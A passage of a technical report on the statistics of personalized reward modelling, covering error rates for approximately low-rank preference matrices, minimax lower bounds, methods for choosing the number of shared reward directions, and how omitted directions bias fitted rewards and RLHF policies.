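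At q = 0, this is the paper's bound for exact rank with an extra factor of 2. For larger q, the exponent on A drops from 1 to (2 − q)/2. The total number of ranked items, kN, appears in A under a square root, so the squared error falls like (kN)^−(1 − q/2), as in the general derivation. The corollary requires the same conditions as the theorem it follows from, so it does not cover annotators who choose between two responses.

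The later result by Negahban and colleagues applies to those annotators. It bounds a weighted error with the same exponent, (2 − q)/2, and holds only when n exceeds a minimum that depends on how often each pair comes up.

Asking each annotator for more comparisons affects the error differently from recruiting more annotators. In the bound by Oh and colleagues, increasing k always lowers the error at the full rate. New users drawn from the same population add rows to the matrix, which makes every singular value grow roughly like √N and ρ like N^(q/2). Ignoring logarithms, the average squared error then falls like N^−(1 − q/2) as long as there are far fewer users than items. Once users greatly outnumber items, recruiting more no longer lowers the average error, because each new user brings new preferences to estimate.

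### Power-law decay

If σj is proportional to j^(−a), the corresponding q is 1/a. With a = 2, for example, the second direction is a quarter as strong as the first, and the tenth is a hundredth as strong. At q = 1/a, the sum of σj^q is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows with the logarithm of the number of directions, but applying the threshold directly to the power law avoids the logarithm.

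About (σ1/t)^(1/a) singular values exceed t. If a is above 1, the kept and dropped directions both contribute a multiple of t^(2−1/a), and the squared error falls like

n^−(1 − 1/(2a)).

If the singular values follow 10/j² (10, 2.5, 1.11, 0.63, 0.4 and so on), the best choice at t = 0.5 is to keep four directions. Keeping them adds 1.0 to the error bound, and dropping the rest adds about 1.1. With 16 times as much data, t falls to 0.125 and the best choice is to keep eight. The bound falls from 2.1 to 0.27, a factor of 7.7, which is close to the predicted 16^0.75 = 8. If only the first four singular values were nonzero, the bound would fall by a factor of 16.

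| Spectrum | Squared error falls like | Data needed to halve it | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact low rank | n^−1 | 2 times | 10 times |
| a = 3 | n^−0.83 | 2.3 times | 16 times |
| a = 2 | n^−0.75 | 2.5 times | 22 times |
| a = 1.5 | n^−0.67 | 2.8 times | 32 times |

As a approaches 1, the last two columns approach 4 and 100. Halving the error once takes only slightly more samples than it would with exact low rank, but the extra factor multiplies with each further halving. The table compares two sample sizes for the same matrix, so the very large constants in the theorems cancel. The comparison assumes that the actual error falls at the same rate as the bound.

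The only direct check of the theory here comes from simulations in Negahban and Wainwright (2010). They used square matrices with 40 to 100 rows that satisfied the ball condition with q = 0.5, added Gaussian noise to randomly sampled entries, and averaged the squared error over 25 trials. The theory predicts that the error in this case depends on the sample size n only through n/(ρ^(4/3)·m·log m). Plotted against this quantity, the error curves for different matrix sizes nearly coincided. This supports the predicted effect of matrix size but is only indirect evidence for the exponent of 0.75, since the curves would coincide for any error that depends on the rescaled sample size alone. The simulations also used noisy numerical readings rather than choices.

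The theorems for choices contain the tail sum, while the theorem by Koltchinskii and colleagues contains the tail energy. Under the power law with a above 1, both bounds have the same exponent, but the tail-sum bound is about 1.5 times as large as the other at a = 2 and about 6 times as large at a = 1.1. For a between ½ and 1, the tail sum keeps growing as the matrix gets larger, but the tail-energy bound still falls like n^−(1 − 1/(2a)). The available theory for choices is therefore much too pessimistic only if the singular values decay slowly.

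All these rates require the number of estimated directions to grow with the data, like n^(1/(2a)). A system that fixes eight shared reward functions follows the curve until t drops below the eighth singular value, and soon afterwards its error levels off. (How to choose the rank from data is a separate problem.)

### The matching lower bound

A better algorithm might conceivably recover the 1/n rate. Negahban and Wainwright prove that none can, at least for the whole class of approximately low-rank matrices and for noisy readings of single entries. They consider m × m matrices in the Schatten-q ball whose largest entry is not too far above the typical one. For every estimator, however much computing time it uses, some matrix in this class gives an expected squared error of at least

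c · min{ ρ·(ν²m/n)^(1−q/2), ν²m²/n },

where ν is the noise level and c is a constant. The first term matches their upper bound up to constants, the cap on large entries and a power of log m. Over these classes, then, the slower rate belongs to the problem and not to the nuclear-norm method.

For any rank r, the proof constructs about ¼·exp(rm/128) matrices of rank r that all have the same norm δ and lie at least δ apart. If δ² is a small enough multiple of ν²rm/n, then n noisy readings contain too little information to identify which matrix produced them. Every method then picks the wrong matrix at least half the time, so it must make a squared error of order δ². Negahban and Wainwright then make r as large as they can while keeping the matrices in the ball, which is roughly ρ·(n/m)^(q/2). This is the same effective rank as in the upper bound, and the r singular values of these matrices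 are all about the size of the noise threshold.

The hard cases therefore have a block of similar singular values at the threshold rather than a smooth decay. A population whose singular values follow an exact power law might be easier to estimate. *On the Power of Truncated SVD for General High-rank Matrix Estimation Problems* (2017) defines this narrower class for symmetric matrices with eigenvalues exactly j^(−a), and poses its minimax rate as an open question. A much faster rate would be surprising, because about half of a power-law matrix's singular values above the threshold are within a factor of 2^a of it, so this matrix also has many directions that are barely distinguishable from noise.

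For rankings, Oh and colleagues state a lower bound only for exact rank r. But their proof also uses many rank-r matrices of limited norm, which fit inside a Schatten-q ball if r is chosen as above. The same slow rate in the total amount of data therefore follows for rankings, as long as the reward range stays fixed.

Rohde and Tsybakov (2011), in *Estimation of High-Dimensional Low-Rank Matrices*, treat a more general model with Gaussian noise, which includes a set of linear regressions with one parameter vector per task. With users as tasks, this is the preference matrix observed through numerical ratings. They limit the rank to r and the Schatten-q sum to ρ at the same time. If D is the larger dimension of the matrix and n the total number of observations, their lower bound is proportional, in suitable units, to the smallest of

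- rD/n
- ρ·(D/n)^(1−q/2)
- ρ^(2/q).

With very little data, the last term is the smallest. It is the largest squared norm a matrix in the ball can have, so it is also the worst-case error of guessing that every reward is zero. The slow rate applies to intermediate amounts of data. With enough data, the first term is the smallest and the rate returns to 1/n, but r is now the full rank allowed, which may be as large as min(N, d).

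A finite matrix has finitely many singular values, so it must eventually reach this last stage, but getting there can take a very large number of comparisons. If there are 200 directions with a = 2 and the data are enough to estimate eight of them, estimating all 200 takes 25⁴, or about 390,000, times as many comparisons.

### A flat spectrum

A small model captures less when the singular values decay more slowly. Of 200 directions, the strongest eight contain more than 99.9% of the energy at a = 2, 93% at a = 1 and 46% at a = ½. If all 200 are equally strong, any eight contain 4%. At a = ½ or below, the formula for the rate gives an exponent of zero or less, and no rate holds regardless of the size of the matrix.

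Suppose that N is smaller than d and that all N singular values equal s. With t below s, the threshold keeps every direction. The 2009 theorem by Negahban and Wainwright for regression with many outputs, here the users, then gives a squared error of order

ν²·N·(N + d)/n,

where n is the number of observations per user. They note that without any constraint on the matrix, one would expect at best ν²·Nd/n. For 200 users and 4,096 features, the low-rank bound has 859,200 in place of the full count of 819,200 parameters, so it offers no gain. Changing q does not help. The sum ρ is N·s^q, which makes the bound N·s^q·t^(2−q), and for t below s this is smallest at q = 0.

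With t above s, the bound is lowest if the model drops every direction and predicts that all users are indifferent. Each extra direction adds the same amount of estimation error and removes the same amount of approximation error, so the total changes linearly with r and is lowest at one of the ends, never at a rank in between. The exact parameter count r(N + d − r) grows more slowly as r increases, which favors the ends even more strongly.

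Real users also share some preferences, such as a liking for accurate answers. These would appear as one or a few large singular values above the flat part, and the best model would then keep either only the directions with those large values or all directions.

A spectrum that is flat over only some directions is less of a problem. If 200 people disagree in exactly 50 equally strong ways, the matrix has rank 50, and a rank-50 model has 212,300 free parameters, about 26% of the full count. Sharing data across users still helps, though far less than at rank 8. A rank-8 model of that population would miss 84% of the energy.

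## Choosing the rank when there is no true rank

The nuclear-norm bounds hold for every r at once, so they don't require choosing one. A system with a fixed number of shared reward functions, such as *LoRe*, requires choosing that number. If Θ* had exactly eight nonzero singular values, eight would be the obvious choice, though not always the best one. But if the singular values taper off gradually, Θ* may have full rank, in which case its rank doesn't help with the choice.

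### What a direction costs

Suppose each of N users makes n comparisons. The average squared error per user of a rank-r fit is roughly

τ·r(N + d − r)/(N·n) + (tail energy)/N.

The first term, the estimation error, is the number of free parameters times τ/n, divided by N, the number of users. The second term is the approximation error.

If the feature differences are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the noise per comparison, τ, is the inverse of the curvature of the logistic loss. That curvature is at most ¼, a bound Lee and colleagues use in the proofs for their method, LoCo-RLHF. So τ is at least 4, and it is close to 4 when most choices are near even odds. Under the same assumption, the squared error in a user's reward vector equals the average squared error in that user's predicted reward differences.

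The formula is a first-order count, not a theorem. *Optimal selection of reduced rank estimators of high-dimensional matrices* (Bunea, She and Wegkamp, 2010) proves a bound of the same form for numerical ratings when all users rate the same items. One version of that bound multiplies the tail energy by 4 and the noise term by 12. These constants are too loose for choosing a rank, so the example below uses the first-order count.

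Suppose there are 200 users, 50 features and 100 comparisons per user, with τ = 4. If the j-th direction has an energy per user, σj²/N, of 1/j², the energies are 1, 0.25, 0.11, 0.06 and so on. A model that predicts indifference for everyone has an error of 1.63, the sum of all 50 energies.

| Rank | Estimation error | Approximation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.625 | 0.675 |
| 2 | 0.099 | 0.375 | 0.474 |
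| 3 | 0.148 | 0.264 | 0.412 |
| 4 | 0.197 | 0.202 | 0.398 |
| 5 | 0.245 | 0.162 | 0.407 |
| 10 | 0.480 | 0.075 | 0.555 |

Rank 4 has the lowest error, but the errors for ranks 3 to 5 are within 4% of each other. Fitting at the true rank, 50, amounts to fitting each user separately. By the same calculation, its error is 2.0, which is worse than predicting indifference for everyone.

Raising the rank from r − 1 to r adds N + d − 2r + 1 parameters and takes σr² out of the tail. The extra direction is worth keeping only if

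σr²/N > τ(N + d − 2r + 1)/(N·n).

In the example, the fourth direction has an energy of 0.0625 and costs 0.0486. The fifth has an energy of 0.04 and costs 0.0482.

For small r, each added direction increases the estimation error by about (τ/n)·(1 + d/N), which is 0.04 + 0.01 here. The 0.04 comes from estimating each user's weight on the direction, and the 0.01 comes from estimating the direction itself with data from all 200 users. Recruiting more users would remove at most the 0.01, and the fifth direction would then remove only as much error as it adds. Asking every user for twice as many comparisons would halve both terms.

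Setting τ to 4 is slightly optimistic. Typical reward differences in this population are about 1.3, so with normally distributed features the curvature averages about 0.19 and τ is a little above 5. At that value, including the fourth direction removes about as much error as it adds.

### Why the best rank grows with the data

The next table keeps the population the same and changes only the number of comparisons per user.

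| Comparisons per user | Best rank | Error at the best rank | Error at rank 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.398 | 0.398 |
| 400 | 9 | 0.194 | 0.251 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 0.115 | 0.221 |
| 4,000 | 32 | 0.046 | 0.206 |

The estimation error added by each direction falls like 1/n, so more data makes weaker directions worth keeping. A rank tuned on a pilot study will usually be too low for the full dataset. At 1,000 comparisons per user, staying at rank 4 nearly doubles the error.

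The number of features matters just as much. The Community Alignment experiment of Eldagla and colleagues used 4,096 features and 200 users who each made 225 comparisons. With those figures, the parameter count gives an estimation error of about 0.38 per direction, nearly eight times that in the example, and few ways of disagreeing would be worth modelling. Correlated features or a penalty on large weights can greatly reduce this error. For real embeddings, the formula therefore needs an effective number of features in place of d, which is hard to know in advance.

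### Weak directions cost more

The count implies that every direction adds about the same error. But noise also tilts the fitted directions away from the true ones, and it tilts weak directions the most.

Gavish and Donoho (2013) analyze this effect in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)* for a low-rank matrix with independent noise of equal variance in every entry. Their estimator keeps the largest singular values of the noisy matrix and sets the rest to zero. If the loss is squared error and the features are uncorrelated, a rank-r fit to preference data is equivalent to fitting each user separately, stacking the results into a matrix and keeping its r largest singular values.

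Write v = τ/n for the noise variance of one entry, β = d/N for the shape of the matrix and s = σj²/N for the energy of a direction. In the limit of large matrices with a fixed rank, keeping the direction costs

v·(1 + β + 3βv/s).

The term v(1 + β) comes from the plain count, and the remainder grows as s shrinks. The derivation uses the squared distance between a true layer and its fitted version, which equals the sum of their squared sizes minus twice their overlap. Noise makes the fitted layer larger and also reduces the overlap.

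In the example v is 0.04 and β is 0.25.

| Direction | True energy (the error if dropped) | Energy in the fitted matrix | Error if kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.050 | 0.051 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.302 | 0.055 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0.165 | 0.061 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.119 | 0.069 |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.080 |

The fourth direction now adds more error than it removes, so the best rank falls from 4 to 3, with an error of 0.43. In general, at this value of β, a direction is worth keeping only if its energy is above 1.69v, compared with about 1.25v under the plain count. With 1,000 comparisons per user, the best rank falls from 15 to 12.

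Noise inflates the fitted energies. The fourth direction appears almost twice as strong as it is, and the strongest direction of pure noise has a fitted energy of v(1 + √β)², which is 0.09. Keeping every direction whose fitted energy exceeds 0.05 would therefore include many that are only noise. Gavish and Donoho's rule corrects for the inflation by keeping only directions with fitted energies above 0.124.

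For the fourth direction, the correlation between the fitted and true directions in feature space is 0.88, but the correlation between the fitted and true user weights is only 0.74. Both correlations are zero in the limit for any direction with energy below v√β, which is 0.02 here. The eighth and later directions fall below this level, so keeping one of them would add 0.09 of noise and recover no signal.

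Owen and Wang (2015), in *Bi-cross-validation for factor analysis*, build their simulations around the same distinctions between factors that are too small to detect, factors that are detectable but too weak to improve the estimate, and factors that are useful. In the worked example, directions 1 to 3 are useful, 4 to 7 are detectable but not worth keeping, and the other 43 are undetectable.

In simulations, Gavish and Donoho found the formula inaccurate when the rank was not small compared with the matrix, for instance at rank 4 in a 50 × 50 matrix. The example in this report has 50 features and a long tail, so the choice between ranks 3 and 4 is too close to trust, and the figure of 12 is even rougher.

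### Finding the true rank and minimising the error

Even when there is a true rank, it is not always the best rank to fit. Suppose the first five directions in the example were the only ones. A rank-5 fit would have an error of 0.32 by Gavish and Donoho's formula. Dropping the fourth and fifth directions, although both are real, would lower the error to 0.27. Gavish and Donoho prove that, in the limit, the best threshold is never worse than truncating at the true rank and is sometimes better.

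A developer who wants accurate reward predictions should choose the rank r that minimises prediction error, whereas someone studying how many ways people disagree has reason to look for the true rank. Some methods for choosing r aim to minimise error and others to find the true rank, but researchers often test them only in cases where both aims lead to the same r.

**Information criteria.** Lee and colleagues fit every candidate rank and choose the one that minimises the average negative log-likelihood plus a penalty. With n′ comparisons in total, the penalty is 0.1·log(n′)/n′ for each free parameter. The log(n′) factor is meant to make the criterion select the true rank as the data grow. In their simulation it did so more reliably with more data, but they tested only a true rank of 3. They also used a diagonal parameter matrix whose nonzero entries were all 2, which is close to the easiest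 case because the singular values drop directly from 2 to zero.

In the worked example, the penalty used by Lee and colleagues is almost the same as that of the Akaike information criterion, which is designed to give low prediction error. The Bayesian information criterion, which is designed to find the true model, has a penalty about five times as large. Per parameter, the Akaike penalty is 1/n′ and the Bayesian penalty is log(n′)/(2n′). The example has 20,000 comparisons in total, and log(20,000) is about 9.9, so the Bayesian penalty is about 4.95/n′ and the one used by Lee and colleagues is about 0.99/n′.

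Adding a direction with fitted energy f lowers the average loss by about f/(2τ). Given their penalties, the first two criteria keep the five directions with fitted energy above roughly 0.10, while the Bayesian criterion requires about 0.50 and keeps one. So at this sample size, a criterion designed to find the true rank behaves like one designed to minimise error, only because of the constant 0.1.

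Bunea and colleagues minimise squared error plus a fixed penalty for each unit of rank. This amounts to keeping only the singular values of the fitted ratings that exceed a threshold. They prove separate theorems about the error and the rank.

The error theorem is an oracle inequality over all fixed ranks, and it holds for any spectrum. The rank theorem concerns what the paper calls the effective rank, the number of singular values above the noise level. The paper gives the example of a matrix of rank 100 with three large singular values and 97 close to zero, for which 3 is a more sensible answer than 100. But the rank theorem guarantees the right answer only if the singular values drop clearly at the threshold.

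A smooth spectrum has no such drop, so the rank guarantee is not useful for a population like the one in the worked example, although the error guarantee is. The third direction there is 0.33, the fourth is 0.25 and the noise level is 0.30, all measured as square roots of energy per user, so the effective rank is 3. To guarantee an estimate of exactly 3, the theorem requires noise below 0.04, which is half the difference between 0.33 and 0.25. Reaching that level would take about 50 times as many comparisons, and with that many, the best rank by the plain count would be 38.

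**Thresholding separate fits.** *Learning from Similar Linear Representations* (Tian, Gu and Feng, 2023) studies tasks whose r-dimensional subspaces are close but not identical. Here the tasks are users. The preference matrix may then have full rank, but its singular values still drop after the r-th, so there is still an r to estimate. The algorithm fits each user separately, shortens unusually long reward vectors to limit the influence of outliers, and stacks the results. It then divides the stacked matrix by √N and counts the singular values above a threshold, which is proportional to √((d + log N)/n) when there are no outliers.

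They prove that the count equals r with high probability if the subspaces are close enough. If the subspaces are far apart, the count can be wrong, but this does little harm because their estimators then fall back to the error rate of separate fits. Simulations with true ranks of 5 and 10 agree with both results but don't test borderline directions. In one setting with rank 5, for example, the true directions have an average energy of about 1.3, while the threshold corresponds to an energy of 0.13.

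The first step can fail when the data are binary choices. With 100 comparisons and 50 features, even if the choices are coin flips, there is a 50% chance that some linear reward reproduces all of them, and the logistic fit then has no finite solution. The theorem of Tian and colleagues for logistic models avoids this by requiring n to be well above r·d, which is even more than the theorem of Zhong and colleagues requires.

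**Nuclear-norm penalties.** The rank of a nuclear-norm fit can be used as an estimate of the number of shared directions. Koltchinskii and colleagues prove that their version recovers the true rank with probability close to 1. But the penalty that gives the right rank may not give the smallest error. In a simulation with a true rank of 10, Bunea and colleagues found that no single penalty gave both. They propose counting only the singular values above a further threshold, then refitting at that rank without the nuclear-norm penalty.

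The mismatch arises because the nuclear norm shrinks directions as well as dropping them. In the analysis by Gavish and Donoho, the best amount to subtract from each singular value is exactly the noise level. This keeps every detectable direction but shrinks the barely detectable ones almost to zero, so they add little error. It also increases the error on the strong directions. In the worked example, the error on the first direction rises from 0.05 to 0.11.

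The next table applies their formulas to the worked example. In the last row, each fitted layer is multiplied by the factor that minimises its error. Gavish and Donoho show that no rule based on singular values can do better.

| Method | Directions kept | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian information criterion | 1 | 0.68 |
| Threshold of Gavish and Donoho | 3 | 0.43 |
| Criterion of Lee and colleagues, or Akaike's | 5 | 0.48 |
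| Subtracting the noise level (nuclear norm) | 7 | 0.51 |
| Best shrinkage | 7 | 0.36 |

The best shrinkage keeps more than twice as many directions as the best truncation and still has a lower error. The best rank therefore depends on the estimator as well as on the population and the amount of data. The nuclear norm does poorly here partly because one direction holds most of the spectrum's energy. For square matrices, Gavish and Donoho find that subtraction has a lower error than truncation for a direction right at the cutoff (2.4 against 3, in units of the noise).

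### Validation on held-out comparisons

All the thresholds above depend on the noise level, and most assume that it is the same for every annotator. Owen and Wang point out that random matrix theory offers principled choices for equal noise but not for unequal noise. Preference data have unequal noise, since some annotators make ten times as many comparisons as others and some choose more decisively. To handle unequal noise, Owen and Wang hold out random blocks of the data matrix and pick the number of factors that best predicts those blocks. In their simulations, this method beat many existing ones, especially for large matrices with some fairly weak factors.

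With preference data, individual comparisons can take the place of the entries in a filled-in matrix. A developer can set aside a fifth of each user's comparisons, fit a model of each candidate rank to the rest, and choose the rank with the lowest log loss on the comparisons set aside. This method compares ranks directly by prediction error. It requires no estimate of τ and no assumption about the features, and it works for any estimator, including one with shrinkage.

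Choosing the rank by validation is noisy, but the resulting errors tend to be small. In the worked example, setting aside 20 comparisons per user gives 4,000 for validation. By the plain count, rank 4 then beats rank 1 by about 0.03 in average log loss, with a standard error of 0.006, so validation would almost certainly reject rank 1. Rank 4 beats rank 5 by only 0.0025, with a standard error of 0.003, so validation will often pick rank 5 instead, with almost no loss of accuracy.

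Test error can vary just as little with rank on real data. Tian and colleagues predicted the activities of 30 volunteers from 561 smartphone measurements. The test error of their penalised estimator was 1.33%, 1.25% and 1.36% at ranks 5, 10 and 15, and these differences are smaller than the variation between random splits of the data. An ordinary shared-subspace fit to the same data was still improving at rank 15.

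Validation loss is normally an average over users, so minimising it selects ranks that suit the majority. In the earlier population of 99 like-minded users and one dissenter, the second direction barely affects the average, so a developer with few comparisons per user may well choose rank 1. Checking the loss separately for the worst-served users would reveal the problem, but only if each of them has enough held-out comparisons.

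## What the learned subspace and the policy inherit from the discarded part

Suppose a developer fits a rank-r model to people whose preference matrix Θ* has rank greater than r. As the number of comparisons grows without limit, estimation error vanishes and the fit converges to a particular rank-r matrix. As the first section noted, this matrix may differ from Θ* without its tail, and the policy inherits any difference.

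### The limit of a fit with too few directions

If a user picks A with probability p and the model predicts q, the model's expected log loss exceeds the lowest possible value by

p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

With unlimited data and an optimiser that finds the global minimum, a rank-r Bradley–Terry fit minimises the average of this excess over the users and comparisons in the dataset. *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials* (2014), which studies logistic regressions that omit relevant variables, calls the parameter values at such a limit "least false".

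When the error in a reward difference is small, the excess loss is about half the squared error times the curvature ψ. The curvature is small for lopsided choices, so small errors on them add little loss. If the model predicts indifference, the excess loss is at most log 2, or about 0.69, per comparison, however strong the user's preference is, but squared error in the reward vector has no such limit.

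The ceiling can change which direction the fit keeps. Suppose 20 users have the reward vector (6, 0) and 80 have (0, 2). In every comparison, the responses differ by +1 or −1 on each feature, independently. The singular values of Θ* are 26.8 and 17.9, so its best rank-1 approximation keeps the first feature.

| Feature kept | Squared error, summed over users | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | 0.558 |
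| Second | 720 | 0.431 |

The likelihood fit keeps the second feature, although this more than doubles the squared error. Directions between the two features also have a log loss above 0.431. The model then predicts 50% for choices that the 20 users with the strongest preferences make 99.8% of the time. Validation on held-out log loss would not reveal this problem, because it uses the same criterion as the fit.

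### Dropped directions shrink the kept rewards

Even when the fit keeps the right directions, it underestimates their weights. A user's reward difference between two options is a + b, where a comes from the kept directions and b from the dropped ones. The Bradley–Terry model is equivalent to assuming that the user picks the first option whenever a + b plus logistic noise of fixed scale is positive. If the model leaves out b, then b acts as extra noise. Because the noise scale is fixed, the fit lowers the weights on a instead. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026) gives the same explanation for a related family of models of how people form social ties.

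If b is normally distributed with variance s² and independent of a, the fitted reward difference is approximately

a / √(1 + 0.346·s²).

The constant 0.346 comes from replacing the logistic distribution with a similar normal one.

| Variance of the dropped part, s² | Size of the kept weights, relative to the truth |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 96% |
| 1 | 86% |
| 4 | 65% |
| 9 | 49% |

*Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024) reports a related formula by Neuhaus, in which the bias grows with the omitted variable's variance and coefficient and is zero if either is zero. Linear regression has no such bias when the omitted variable is uncorrelated with the others. A model fitted to numerical ratings would therefore estimate the kept weights without this bias.

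User 1 in the four-user table has the vector (3, 2, 1, 0.5). If the feature differences are uncorrelated with unit variance, and a rank-2 fit keeps only accuracy and length, the dropped variance is 1.25. The two kept weights then shrink from 3 and 2 to about 2.5 and 1.7.

Shrinking all of one user's weights by the same factor doesn't change how the model ranks responses for that user. But RLHF usually trains a policy to maximise reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original language model, and when rewards are smaller, the same penalty restrains the policy more. Shrinkage also distorts the sum of all users' fitted rewards. If two users have equally strong preferences in the kept directions, but the first has nothing dropped and the second has a dropped variance of 4, the second has only 65% of the first's influence on that sum, just because their tastes are more unusual.

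Real features are correlated, so the weights on the kept features absorb part of the weights on the dropped ones. If formal responses in the dataset tend to be long, User 1's weight on length will include some of their taste for formality. This improves predictions on similar responses. But if a policy learns to write long, informal responses, the reward model will overrate them because the correlation no longer holds.

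### A bound that does not assume low rank

*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bounds both the subspace error and the policy's loss without assuming that the true parameters have low rank. Each user's reward model is a pretrained network with an update B·Wi added to its weights. All users share the tall, narrow matrix B, whose columns span an r-dimensional subspace, while Wi is specific to user i.

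The relevant singular values are those of the matrix that holds every user's true update side by side. For linear rewards that start from zero, this is Θ* on its side. Let E be its tail energy and ν = σr²/N the strength of the weakest kept direction per user. The subspace theorem compares the learned subspace with that of the best rank-r approximation. If D² is the sum of the squared sines of the angles between them, then with high probability

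D² ≤ c·( K/(N·n·ν) + (1/ν)·√(E/N) ),

where n is the number of comparisons per user and K measures the complexity of the model. For linear rewards, K is r(d + N) up to logarithms, which is close to the parameter count. More data shrinks the first term but not the second.

The policy theorem bounds how much reward user i loses relative to a target policy. For linear rewards it gives a loss of at most

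c·√( K/(N·n·ν) + (r + log(N/δ))/n + (1/ν)·√(E/N) + bi )

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here bi is the user's own misfit, the squared distance between their true parameters and their part of the best rank-r approximation. For the one dissenter among 99 like-minded users, a rank-1 model has a bi of 9. The constant c includes a concentrability coefficient, as in the bound of Park and colleagues.

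The average of bi over users is exactly E/N. When the tail is small, this average is less than (1/ν)·√(E/N), so the bound on the average loss needs no separate misfit term. If ν is constant, the average bound levels off at a multiple of (E/N)^¼ with unlimited data.

The theorem implies that the number of comparisons needed for an estimation error of ε in the policy's value grows like 1/ε², because the sampling terms are under a square root. The paper instead gives the rate as 1/ε in a remark.

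The proof has four main steps.

1. The estimate has at least as high a likelihood on the data as the best rank-r approximation, since both are in the model class. That approximation in turn fits almost as well as the truth. Its average log-likelihood is lower by at most a multiple of √(E/N).
2. A general result on maximum likelihood turns this into a bound on the squared error in choice probabilities, and then in the parameters. The last conversion requires every change in the parameters to change some choice probabilities. The paper's smoothness assumption does not ensure this, so the comparisons have to vary in every direction, as in the theorem of Zhong and colleagues.
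3. The Davis–Kahan theorem bounds how far a subspace turns when its matrix changes. It gives the bound on D².
4. With the subspace fixed, each user's weights add an error of order r/n and the misfit bi. Taking the square root converts a squared reward error into lost reward.

### Whether the fourth root is a real cost

Because of the fourth root, reducing the average bias by a factor of 10 would require reducing the tail energy by a factor of 10,000. The fourth root comes from two square roots, one in step 1 and one in step 4, and the one in step 1 looks avoidable.

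In step 1, Liu, Wang and colleagues bound the change in log-likelihood by a multiple of the error in the reward difference. They don't use the fact that the true parameters maximise the expected log-likelihood. The expected log-likelihood is flat near its maximum, and it falls short of that maximum by at most one eighth of the squared error. For an evenly matched pair and an error of 0.1, their bound is 0.1, while the expected shortfall is 0.00125.

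The shortfall in a finite dataset can exceed its expected value by chance. But the best rank-r approximation does not depend on the data, so Bernstein's inequality limits the excess to a multiple of E/N plus a term of order 1/(N·n). E/N can then replace √(E/N) in both theorems, which changes the average bias from the fourth root of E/N to its square root.

The remaining square root can be a real cost. If the candidate responses are tied on the kept directions and differ only on a dropped one, the policy has to guess, and the loss is proportional to the dropped weight, which is √bi. Such ties are unusual, though. Suppose the policy chooses between two random responses, and the reward difference has independent normal parts with variance A from the kept directions and e from the dropped ones. Choosing by the kept part alone loses an average of

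0.4·( √(A + e) − √A ),

which is proportional to e when e is small. The next table assumes one kept direction with an energy of 1 per user, the same misfit for everyone and unlimited data, and it sets the constants in the bounds to 1.

| Tail energy per user | Published bound | Bound with the sharper step 1 | Average loss, two random responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.047 |
| 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
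| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00002 |

For User 1, a rank-2 model that keeps accuracy and length would pick the worse of two random responses about 10% of the time. Most of these mistakes are between responses of similar value, so User 1 loses only 4.5% of the improvement that a perfect model would bring over a random choice. User 1 loses the same share when the policy picks the best of many responses, as long as the rewards are normally distributed. The dissenter in the 99-to-1 population loses the whole improvement, since a rank-1 model predicts nothing about their choices.

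### An ambiguous subspace can still predict well

The Davis–Kahan bound is the size of the change in the matrix divided by a gap between singular values. If someone adds noise to Θ* and keeps the r strongest directions, that gap is σr − σr+1. When this gap is small, a little noise can rotate the subspace a lot.

This gap does not appear in the theorem of Liu, Wang and colleagues. Their estimate has rank r, so its next singular value is zero and the gap in their proof is σr itself. The bound is still weak when σr+1 is nearly as large as σr, because the change in the numerator is now the distance from Θ* to a rank-r matrix, whose square is at least E. The bound on D² is then close to 1 or above it, which allows a learned direction to be entirely wrong.

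A wrong direction need not hurt the average prediction. Suppose the fit should keep direction r but keeps a mixture of directions r and r + 1, turned by an angle φ. If the weights are otherwise right, this adds

(σr² − σr+1²)·sin²φ

to the summed squared error. With energies of 1.00 and 0.99 per user, swapping the directions completely adds just 0.01 per user. The gap that does most harm is about as large as the noise. If the gap is much smaller, confusing the directions costs little, and if it is much larger, the data rule out the confusion.

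Individual users may still notice which direction the model drops. Suppose 100 people care about formality with a weight of 1.01, another 100 care about humour with a weight of 1, and the model can keep only one of these directions. The average misfit is about 0.5 either way, but each person's misfit is either zero or about 1. Retraining on a slightly different sample could swap which group the model fits without changing the average accuracy.

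### Confidence sets that are too narrow

Pessimistic methods guard against estimation error by building a confidence set of plausible reward parameters and choosing the policy with the best worst-case reward within it. This works only if the set contains the true parameters.

LoCo-RLHF (Lee et al.) fits a rank-r matrix, which gives r directions for user descriptions and r for response features. It then splits the true matrix into four blocks relative to these directions, according to whether the user side and the response side each lie inside or outside their learned subspace. It drops the block that lies outside both subspaces and re-estimates the other three.

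If m is the length of the descriptions, d the number of features and n the number of comparisons used for re-estimation, their Lemma 1 bounds the error in the three kept blocks by

(1/γ)·( √( C·((m + d)r + log(1/δ))/n ) + ½·Bx·Bφ·S⊥·√((m + d)r) ).

Here γ, which is at most ¼, is the smallest curvature of the loss, Bx and Bφ are upper bounds on the lengths of the description and feature vectors, and S⊥ is an upper bound on the size of the dropped block. When the true rank is exactly r, the dropped block is a product of two subspace errors. It shrinks like 1/n, faster than the sampling term, so it soon becomes negligible. When the matrix has a tail, the dropped block has size √E even if the subspaces are estimated perfectly, so it doesn't vanish as n grows.

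The radius that Lee and colleagues use in practice is 5·√((m + d)r/n), without the S⊥ term. They chose the factor of 5 in simulations whose true rank was exactly 3. With their 20 description features and 29 response features, the radius is 0.61 at 10,000 comparisons. If Bx and Bφ are 1, a dropped block of size 0.1 makes the second term of the lemma at least 2.4. That term is an upper bound, so the actual displacement may be much smaller, but the term stays the same as n grows, while the practical radius shrinks toward zero. Lee and colleagues leave robustness to a misspecified model to future work.

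The shrinkage described earlier is one such displacement. Suppose the analyst knows which two directions to keep for User 1 and has 1,000 of that user's comparisons. A 95% interval for the weight on accuracy would run from about 2.2 to 2.8 and miss the true value of 3. More comparisons would narrow the interval around 2.5.

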